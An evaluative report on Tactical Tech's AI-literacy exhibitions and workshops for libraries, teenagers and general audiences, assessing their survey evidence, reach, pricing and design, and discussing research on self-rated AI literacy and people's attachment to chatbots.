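The evaluation draws on two sets of surveys. IFLA collected one reply from library staff for each event. DensityDesign Lab surveyed visitors through a QR code in the exhibition, with one questionnaire for before the visit and one for after. The libraries reported 31,146 visitors. Of these, 1,508 answered the first questionnaire and 783 the second, and people under 18 were the largest age group.

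| Theme | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | Most people rated their knowledge moderate or good, but linked AI mainly to fake accounts, cloned voices and generated messages | More confidence, and a better idea of which scams can use AI |
| Harassment | Most answers were correct, but a big majority thought that family members were unlikely to be harassers | Nearly the same; some people were less confident, and more knew that relatives can do it |
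| Bias in AI images | Most people were neutral on whether the images can be biased | More agreed, but many were still neutral |
| Political influence | 28% were unaware that AI can influence voters, and 32% were neither aware nor unaware | Much more awareness, the largest change of the four |

IFLA suggests that people became less confident in their knowledge of harassment because they realised they had been wrong. That's plausible, since someone who has just learned that relatives can be harassers has good reason to feel less expert. The drop in confidence would then be a small success, even though it looks like a failure.

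The result on political influence is less impressive than it looks. The questionnaire asked how aware people were of "AI's ability to influence voters' political choices", which assumes that AI has this ability. A visitor who had just read a poster about it would naturally answer "aware". The question can't measure whether people have a sensible idea of how large the influence is or which kinds of persuasion work best.

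The neutral answers on images are more surprising, because the statement was only that images from these models *can* be biased. Visitors could leaf through two books on the subject, yet some still answered neutrally. Perhaps they hadn't opened the books, or had noticed that the grids come without real figures for comparison.

All four results have a more basic problem, which is that about half as many people answered the second questionnaire as the first, and they may not have been typical of those who answered the first. If 40% of visitors already knew about AI in politics, nobody learned anything, and those who knew were twice as likely to fill in the second questionnaire, the share of respondents who knew would still rise from 40% to 57%. Many people also skipped questions, so each question had at most about 500 answers in the first questionnaire and between 300 and 500 in the second.

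The surveys also had no control group, and the partners were evaluating their own project. The libraries could have dealt with much of this simply by giving a random half of visitors the questionnaire on the way in and the other half on the way out, then comparing the answers. The surveys are reasonable evidence that some visitors picked up specific facts, such as that relatives can be harassers, but weak evidence of how much people learned. They don't cover what anyone did afterwards.

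Many media literacy projects offer less evidence of their results. In EMIF's 2023-2024 report, Cristina Pulido of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, who had studied media literacy policies across Europe, said she was most surprised by how few of them were monitored or evaluated. IFLA published its results, including the unflattering ones. EMIF has also planned an independent assessment, but it will cover the fund as a whole.

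Some of the totals don't agree. IFLA counts 63 exhibitions, which matches its figures by country: 16 in Italy, six each in Greece and Romania, and five in each of the other seven countries. Aversa and colleagues give a total of 61, but their figures by country (18 in Italy, six in Greece and five in each of the others) add up to 64. IFLA also reports 658 participants in 26 workshops of 25 to 58 people each, but even if one workshop had 58 people and the rest had 25, the total would be 683. These discrepancies are small, but the visitor total comes from the same kind of local reporting and is best read as an estimate.

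### What the librarians saw

Most library staff felt prepared to talk to the public about the exhibition's themes. About 21% felt only partly prepared and 7% unprepared, either because the subjects were new to them or because they had too little time. Nearly 90% had personally come across online harassment or scams. Many were unsure whether they had come across synthetic media because they doubted they could recognize it. Their doubt was probably justified, since people do badly in tests of this.

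Their own knowledge of AI was mostly limited to using chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most wanted to better understand how the systems work. Visitors were similar. They were most interested in the theme of synthetic media and bias, because they felt it gave them a basis for understanding the other three. Many people seem to want an explanation of how AI works first, which is useful for Tactical Tech to know because its materials focus much more on who owns AI.

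Teenagers were harder to reach. Many had already attended talks and workshops on AI safety, and some had begun to doubt that the harm was as bad as adults said. One youth group in Paterna del Campo, in Spain, said political manipulation didn't affect them because they couldn't vote yet. The librarian there suspected they simply didn't trust politics. Others had firsthand experiences, including contact with online predators, but were reluctant to talk about them in front of adults.

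An exhibition with a poster for each danger is probably wrong for teenagers who are tired of warnings. IFLA writes that AI literacy resources should also cover the technology's advantages, and "Supercharged by AI" has very little on those. Including them might make the warnings more believable, because most teenagers know from their own homework that AI can be useful and will notice if an exhibition leaves that out.

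People over 60 came in smaller numbers but were very interested. They told staff that few AI courses are meant for them, and many described scams or fakes that had affected them. Visitors of various ages took home the Data Detox Kit's AI guide and shared it with family and colleagues. Some students made brochures for their classmates, and some libraries used the material to start drafting their own rules on AI. These are the only signs in the evaluation that people acted on what they had seen, and IFLA doesn't count how many did.

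### Beyond the ten countries

The exhibition kept travelling after the grant ended in May 2025. By October, IFLA had listed Ivory Coast, Bolivia, Colombia and Ireland among the new locations. In Ireland, the University of Limerick's Glucksman Library (2025) showed it that autumn and introduced it to librarians at a regional seminar on AI. Khoj Studios, an arts organisation in New Delhi, lists *Supercharged by AI* among its projects. Tactical Tech also offers the exhibition to conferences and festivals as a pop-up installation.

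Unless someone makes new images for "Stereotype Machines", new hosts will show the ones from 2024, when the model still drew people with too many limbs. A visitor in 2026 may reasonably wonder whether current models produce the same kinds of images. Rerunning the prompts on a newer model would answer that, and showing the two sets side by side might make a better exhibit than either alone. Aversa and colleagues have already had requests to add more countries to the books, and adding them would be a good time to rerun the prompts.

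On 31 March 2026, De Brasdefer and two colleagues from the University of Sheffield were due to present the exhibition at LILAC, a conference for librarians who teach information skills. The conference was at the university, where Layton had given the exhibition two stars the year before. In *#LILAC26 preview*, Grant (2026) promised that delegates would hear about the experiences of hosts around the world and get practical ideas for adapting the material.

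## Exhibitions for teenagers, "Hello AI!" and the workshops

Many teenagers who saw "Supercharged by AI" were tired of warnings, and library visitors of all ages wanted an explanation of how AI works. Tactical Tech already had an exhibition that suits both groups better. It launched "Everywhere, All the Time", for people aged 13 to 19, in April 2024, seven months before the library exhibition opened. According to the launch notice, *Everywhere, All the Time* (2024), Tactical Tech made it with European Schoolnet, IFLA and Save the Children Italy, and the European Union paid part of the cost. Schools, libraries and youth groups can write to Tactical Tech for free files, which are available in ten languages and partly in Arabic.

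### What is on the posters

The fullest description of the exhibition is Tactical Tech's own article in Media & Learning, *New participatory exhibition for teens fosters critical conversations about tech and AI*. One set of posters, "Chitty Chatty Bot Bot", has a main poster on what a large language model is and smaller ones on how developers train it, how it works and why its answers can be biased or wrong. Teenagers then make up a story roughly as an algorithm would, in an activity called "Algorithmic Storytelling". Doing this by hand is a good way to see that a fluent story can be untrue.

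"Living with Algorithms" has examples of software making important decisions about people, a subject the Data Detox Kit's guides barely cover. "Erasing the Internet" is about submarine cables, data centres and satellites, and comes with a quiz on their environmental impact. "A Multi-Player Game" covers the design tricks that keep people playing and how the games industry makes money.

The poster "Workers of the World's Biggest Project" covers hidden labour. Tactical Tech says it is about the "billions of workers" who create, build, maintain and distribute AI and technology, which would be more than half of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. Far fewer people label training data or remove violent posts, and their working conditions are a stronger point than the size of the workforce.

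"My Screen, My Time" is probably the best poster for teenagers who are tired of warnings. They fill in a grid showing how long they spend on each screen activity and how much they enjoy it. Someone who puts two hours of scrolling in the "not much fun" corner has noticed a problem without an adult pointing it out. The guidebook helps teachers run the discussion afterwards.

### How much did the teenagers create?

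"Everywhere, All the Time" is part of What the Future Wants, Tactical Tech's youth programme, which began in 2021 as an adaptation of The Glass Room. Requests from teachers, parents and at least one teenager prompted the programme. In 2019, a 14-year-old in The Hague saw The Glass Room at a conference with her father and asked to host it at her school.

Tactical Tech says it "co-developed" the new exhibition with 300 young people and 100 educators. It explained its method in two articles by Daisy Kidd about the programme's first exhibition. The first, *Co-Creating a Public Education Intervention* (2022), describes the approach as participatory action research, in which the people being studied take part in the research. The approach also drew on peer learning and design thinking, which develops ideas by testing assumptions and prototypes. The facilitators tried not to supply answers, because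 they thought participants would engage very differently if they believed the adults already had them.

The second article, Tactical Tech's *Co-Creation as Methodology for Uncertain Times* (2022), describes the practice. About 200 people aged 13 to 18 took part in around ten workshops over four months in 2021. Each workshop had three parts of up to three hours each. The first dealt with the participants' own experience of technology, the second with the hidden influences on them, and the third with who decides how technology develops.

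In one exercise, participants heard a headline such as "Teenagers are addicted to technology" and placed themselves on a line between "agree" and "disagree". There was almost never a majority on either side. One participant said adults get addicted too. Another had seen a couple out to dinner, the woman on her phone and the man watching football. Some people moved along the line after hearing the others.

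Kidd acknowledges that the team worried it couldn't use the term "co-creation" if participants didn't design and produce the exhibits themselves. It settled on a looser meaning, in which the workshops served as research and Tactical Tech's staff then looked for common themes, adapted some material from The Glass Room and developed the rest. "Consultation" would be more accurate, though this was a much more serious consultation than most teenagers get.

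The same seems true of "Everywhere, All the Time". In Mozilla's *Unboxing AI with the next generation*, Tactical Tech writes that it asked almost 300 teenagers what mattered to them, what worried them and what they expected of the future. One was sad that everything would be online, "including school". Another hoped that nobody would really die, because AI trained on people's personalities could bring them back. The 100 educators said what they needed in order to talk about technology with confidence. They liked the non-judgmental approach and asked for more playful material, more relatable examples and points as concrete as possible.

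The bingo cards and the poster on games fit the educators' requests well, but it is harder to connect a particular poster to something a teenager said. It is unclear whether the 300 include the 200 from 2021. Partners recruited the earlier group through their own networks and open calls, and the later one included the youth panel of Webwise, an Irish internet safety programme, according to Webwise's *Everywhere, All the Time*. Teenagers who volunteer for such a panel are probably more patient with talks about online safety than their classmates.

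### Waking up in 2030

The youth programme also has workshops that teachers can run with or without the posters. The workshop outlined in Tactical Tech's *How Tech Shapes Our Future* (2023) is for 6 to 16 teenagers and takes 150 minutes, including a ten-minute break.

1. **Taking positions (20 minutes).** Participants stand along a line to show how far they agree with statements such as "AI can help us to solve the problems of tomorrow." The facilitator asks people at opposite ends to explain themselves.
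2. **Warm-up (15 minutes).** Pairs discuss what AI is and where they come across it, and the whole group then collects the answers on a board.
3. **Making an object (50 minutes).** The facilitator sets the scene. Some friends have woken up in 2030 with amnesia, and AI is now part of every relationship. Groups of three or four make something that will help explain the change to them, such as a poem, a comic about new social rules or a cardboard model of a communication device.
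4. **Role play (40 minutes).** Each group presents its object to the others, who play the friends with amnesia and ask about the advantages, disadvantages and new social norms. The facilitator stands to one side so that the teenagers talk to one another and not to an authority figure.
5. **Reflection (15 minutes).** Out of role, participants say whether they would like to live in these futures and how likely they think they are.

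The session is well designed for finding out what teenagers think. The last step matters most because it separates what they believe from what they invented for the game.

But the session doesn't teach them much about AI. The facilitator can add examples to the board, such as face recognition or translation, but the outline says a definition isn't necessary. If a group decides that everyone's best friend in 2030 will be a conscious robot, the facilitator is supposed to ask whether that is possible by then, but the outline doesn't help them answer. Running the session after the "Chitty Chatty Bot Bot" posters would give the group something to reason from.

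Tactical Tech's *What The Future Wants* reports 690 events in more than 55 countries and 71,700 young people "engaged in critical conversations". These figures cover the whole youth programme and average about 104 people per event, but reach varied widely. In India, 12 rounds of the first exhibition reached a little over 100 people in total. In Rwanda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, a Catholic students' organisation trained more than 200 students, who then ran workshops for 2,100 others.

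These figures only count people who attended, so they don't measure whether the conversations were critical or whether anyone learned anything. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of "Everywhere, All the Time", "Hello AI!" or Tactical Tech's AI workshops.

### "Hello AI!" and its price

"Hello AI!" is for a general audience and for organisations that want to show an exhibition at an event. Tactical Tech first offered it in 2025 under another name, in Tactical Tech's *AI & Us*, and divided it into three parts:

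- **Demystify** explains what AI is and how it works. It introduces terms such as "transformer" (the design behind most large language models) and "diffusion" (the method behind Stable Diffusion).
- **Confront** covers AI's effects on work, politics and culture, including hidden labour, intellectual property, bias, environmental impact and the power of Big Tech.
- **Navigate** offers toolkits and interactive posters to help visitors make more informed choices.

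The advertisement promised answers to "everything you wanted to know about AI, but were too afraid to ask". This is very different from Kidd's principle of not supplying answers, but adults may want them, judging by the library visitors.

Hosts who ordered by the end of June 2025 paid an early price of €1,000. This covered digital files of the posters, activities and interactive books, an introductory poster with their own logo, workshop outlines, advice on hosting and a one-hour session with other supporters. Hosts paid separately for printing and shipping, and workshops and training were extras.

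This sum is small for a conference but large for a village library. A library that can't afford it can get "Everywhere, All the Time" for free, which covers language models, algorithms, hidden labour and infrastructure, and download "Supercharged by AI", which covers scams, political influence and stereotypes. It would miss the newer posters and the advice, but would still cover most of the subjects. Charging organisations that can afford it seems reasonable, and it brings in some money that doesn't come from a donor like Google.

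### A host in Romania

Asociația Techsoup, a Romanian non-profit that supports teachers, students and other non-profits, showed "Hello AI!" at its fifteenth anniversary event. Techsoup wanted guests to discuss how much of their agency they hand over to their tools and how they could take it back. *Reclaiming Agency in the Age of AI*, Tactical Tech's profile of Techsoup, reports that many guests said they rarely get time to think critically about the tools they use every day. Visitors were often surprised by how much technology they used.

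These reactions are encouraging, but most guests at a non-profit's anniversary party are its supporters. Some worked in technology or education and had probably thought about the subject before. The profile doesn't include a visitor count or any test of what people learned.

Techsoup trained more than 3,000 teachers in digital citizenship and democratic skills through initiatives such as its Digital Civic Incubator. This training was separate from the exhibition, so the figure doesn't measure the exhibition's reach. It also doesn't show what the teachers learned or whether they taught differently afterwards. It shows that Techsoup has contacts in many schools, which is useful in a host.

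Techsoup planned to use those contacts in 2026 to take the exhibition to youth festivals and to schools in smaller towns. itmania.ro, a Romanian technology site, announced a stop at the One World Romania film festival in Bucharest on 27 and 28 April, during the festival's days for secondary-school pupils. Techsoup scheduled a workshop alongside the exhibition on how much time young people spend online, who has access to their data and how platforms influence their behaviour. The school visits would be a much better test of the exhibition than the anniversary, because the pupils haven't chosen to come and a teacher could easily ask them a few questions before the visit and again a month later.

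### The standard workshop

Tactical Tech offers a package of four workshop sessions for all ages and levels of knowledge. The first explains what AI is, how it works and how it affects people and the planet. The second explains algorithms and how they relate to machine learning. The other two are about bias and online harassment, and include strategies for dealing with them. Much of this material matches the posters and guides, so a host can combine them easily.

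None of the four sessions is specifically about people's relationships with chatbots. By 2026, Tuszynski had come to see these relationships as the main obstacle in his own workshops. In "Don't show me your AI. It is rude!", he writes that everyone in the room now uses AI, whether they want to or not, and that many mistake experience with prompts for an understanding of the technology and the business behind it. When he brings up labour abuse, personal data or military uses, participants respond by saying how much they depend on their favourite bot. He concludes that the Eliza effect has "infected" almost all of them and undermines critical discussion.

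This is one facilitator's observation, and Tuszynski himself calls the number of workshops "statistically insignificant". There is research to compare it with, though.

### Do people overrate what they know?

Tuszynski has fairly good reason to distrust people's ratings of their own knowledge. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that self-reports of AI literacy agreed poorly with objective measures. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, also found limited agreement between the two. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-ratings didn't predict how well they managed an AI system during a science task or how well they did in the end.

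But some people underrate themselves, so a poor match doesn't mean everybody is overconfident. In *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026), over 60% of students called themselves very or extremely familiar with generative AI, yet they were only moderately confident in later answers. The researchers suspect that the familiarity hides gaps in competence. The difference could also mean that the students know the limits of their competence.

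*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) is a better check on Tuszynski's diagnosis because it covers Italians of all ages. Chatbot users were almost exactly neutral on whether they knew the technology well, averaging 0.06 on a five-point scale centred on zero. About half had received no training. They don't sound like Tuszynski's self-declared experts. But his participants are students, journalists, creative workers and people who decide on funding, and may well be more confident than the public.

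The science-task study also suggests that evaluations of Tactical Tech's workshops should not rely on how participants rate themselves. Its AI literacy workshop improved how students managed the AI, but their ratings of themselves hardly changed, so a questionnaire about confidence would have missed the improvement. In the assessment he gives before each session, Tuszynski could ask people to explain why a chatbot sometimes invents a book title, rather than ask how advanced they are.

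### Attachment and dependence

"Almost everyone" probably overstates how common attachment is. Tuszynski cites a *Harvard Business Review* article in which Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI in 2025. But Zao-Sanders worked largely from online forum posts, and people are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a personal crisis than about one that helped with a routine task. When Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, classified ChatGPT messages that year, only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

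The change seems real. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, found that posts about emotional engagement began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. These included posts about using the chatbot for mental health support and about becoming attached to a model. This fits Tuszynski's sense that his workshops were different two or three years earlier, although forum posts can't show how common such feelings are among all users.

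Tuszynski also uses "Eliza effect" to mean both overestimating a system that talks and depending on one. The first is the usual meaning, as in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026). Dependence is different, because a student may know that ChatGPT is a program and still feel unable to write an essay without it.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) supports this distinction. Very few of the young adults studied used chatbots for companionship, but the researchers still saw emotional effects from general use. Participants who considered themselves dependent also had more positive views of AI. That could explain why Tuszynski meets resistance, although it may be that liking AI leads people to use it more.

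Explaining how a language model produces its sentences may help someone who thinks the chatbot understands them. It probably won't help the student with the essay, who needs practice writing without a chatbot.

### No shaming

Tuszynski responds by accepting the attachment and not shaming people for it, since admitting to a dependency is hard and takes time. He then shows examples of how artists, researchers and activists have responded to AI.

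The best of them teach through experience. CalcGPT, by Calvin Liang, is a parody calculator that runs on generative AI and, unlike an ordinary calculator, may give different answers to the same sum. In "Human Perceptron", by the art group RYBN, participants act out how an early kind of neural network works. Tuszynski found RYBN's exercises tedious at times but fun.

In January 2026, more than 40 residents of Quilicura, a Chilean community surrounded by data centres that use a lot of water, spent twelve hours answering over 25,000 prompts themselves. Tuszynski asked them to explain an organisation's strategy and, after a wait, got a one-sentence answer that was "spot on".

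Tuszynski also uses maps and investigations. Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler's *Anatomy of an AI System* traces the materials, labour and data behind one Amazon Echo speaker. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, content moderators and data labellers document their own working conditions. Tuszynski warns that a map of business deals doesn't show what the deals led to, and points out that one map of data centres seems to place an OpenAI site in China when it is in Wisconsin.

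However, many of the selected maps are about labour, military uses and concentrated power, the subjects Tuszynski says participants brush aside. A better map may not persuade someone who has just said that a chatbot helps them sleep. Tuszynski says the examples have worked with many groups, but he doesn't explain how he could tell.

He also uses the language of infection, asking for exercises that could reduce the Eliza effect until someone finds a "vaccine", which is hard to reconcile with not shaming people. Someone who says a chatbot helped them through a bad month is giving evidence of a benefit, and a facilitator should weigh it like any other evidence. Neither this evidence nor the point about underpaid workers refutes the other.

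*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what he is looking for. It suggests stepping back from the conversation now and then to recall how the system works. A workshop could turn this into an exercise that doesn't require participants to give up their chatbots. They describe a quarrel to a chatbot from their own side, then start a new conversation and describe it from the other person's. If the chatbot sympathises with both, participants see for themselves that it can take either side of the same quarrel.

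Tactical Tech has since begun to address dependence directly. *Supercharged Human?*, an EU-funded project with Save the Children Italy and the French non-profit Savoir Devenir, runs in 12 European countries from 2025 to 2027. Tactical Tech's *In The Loop April 2026* (2026) announced a set of adaptable teaching tools, a field guide for educators and a toolkit for adults and teenagers to use together.

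Tactical Tech's *Supercharged Human?* website promises "honest conversations" about AI's possibilities, limits and impacts. But it replies "Thanks, but no thanks" to the claims that AI systems are generally smarter than humans, that they are a new frontier for creativity and that they are inevitable. The 2021 facilitators would instead have read those claims aloud and asked the teenagers where they stood.
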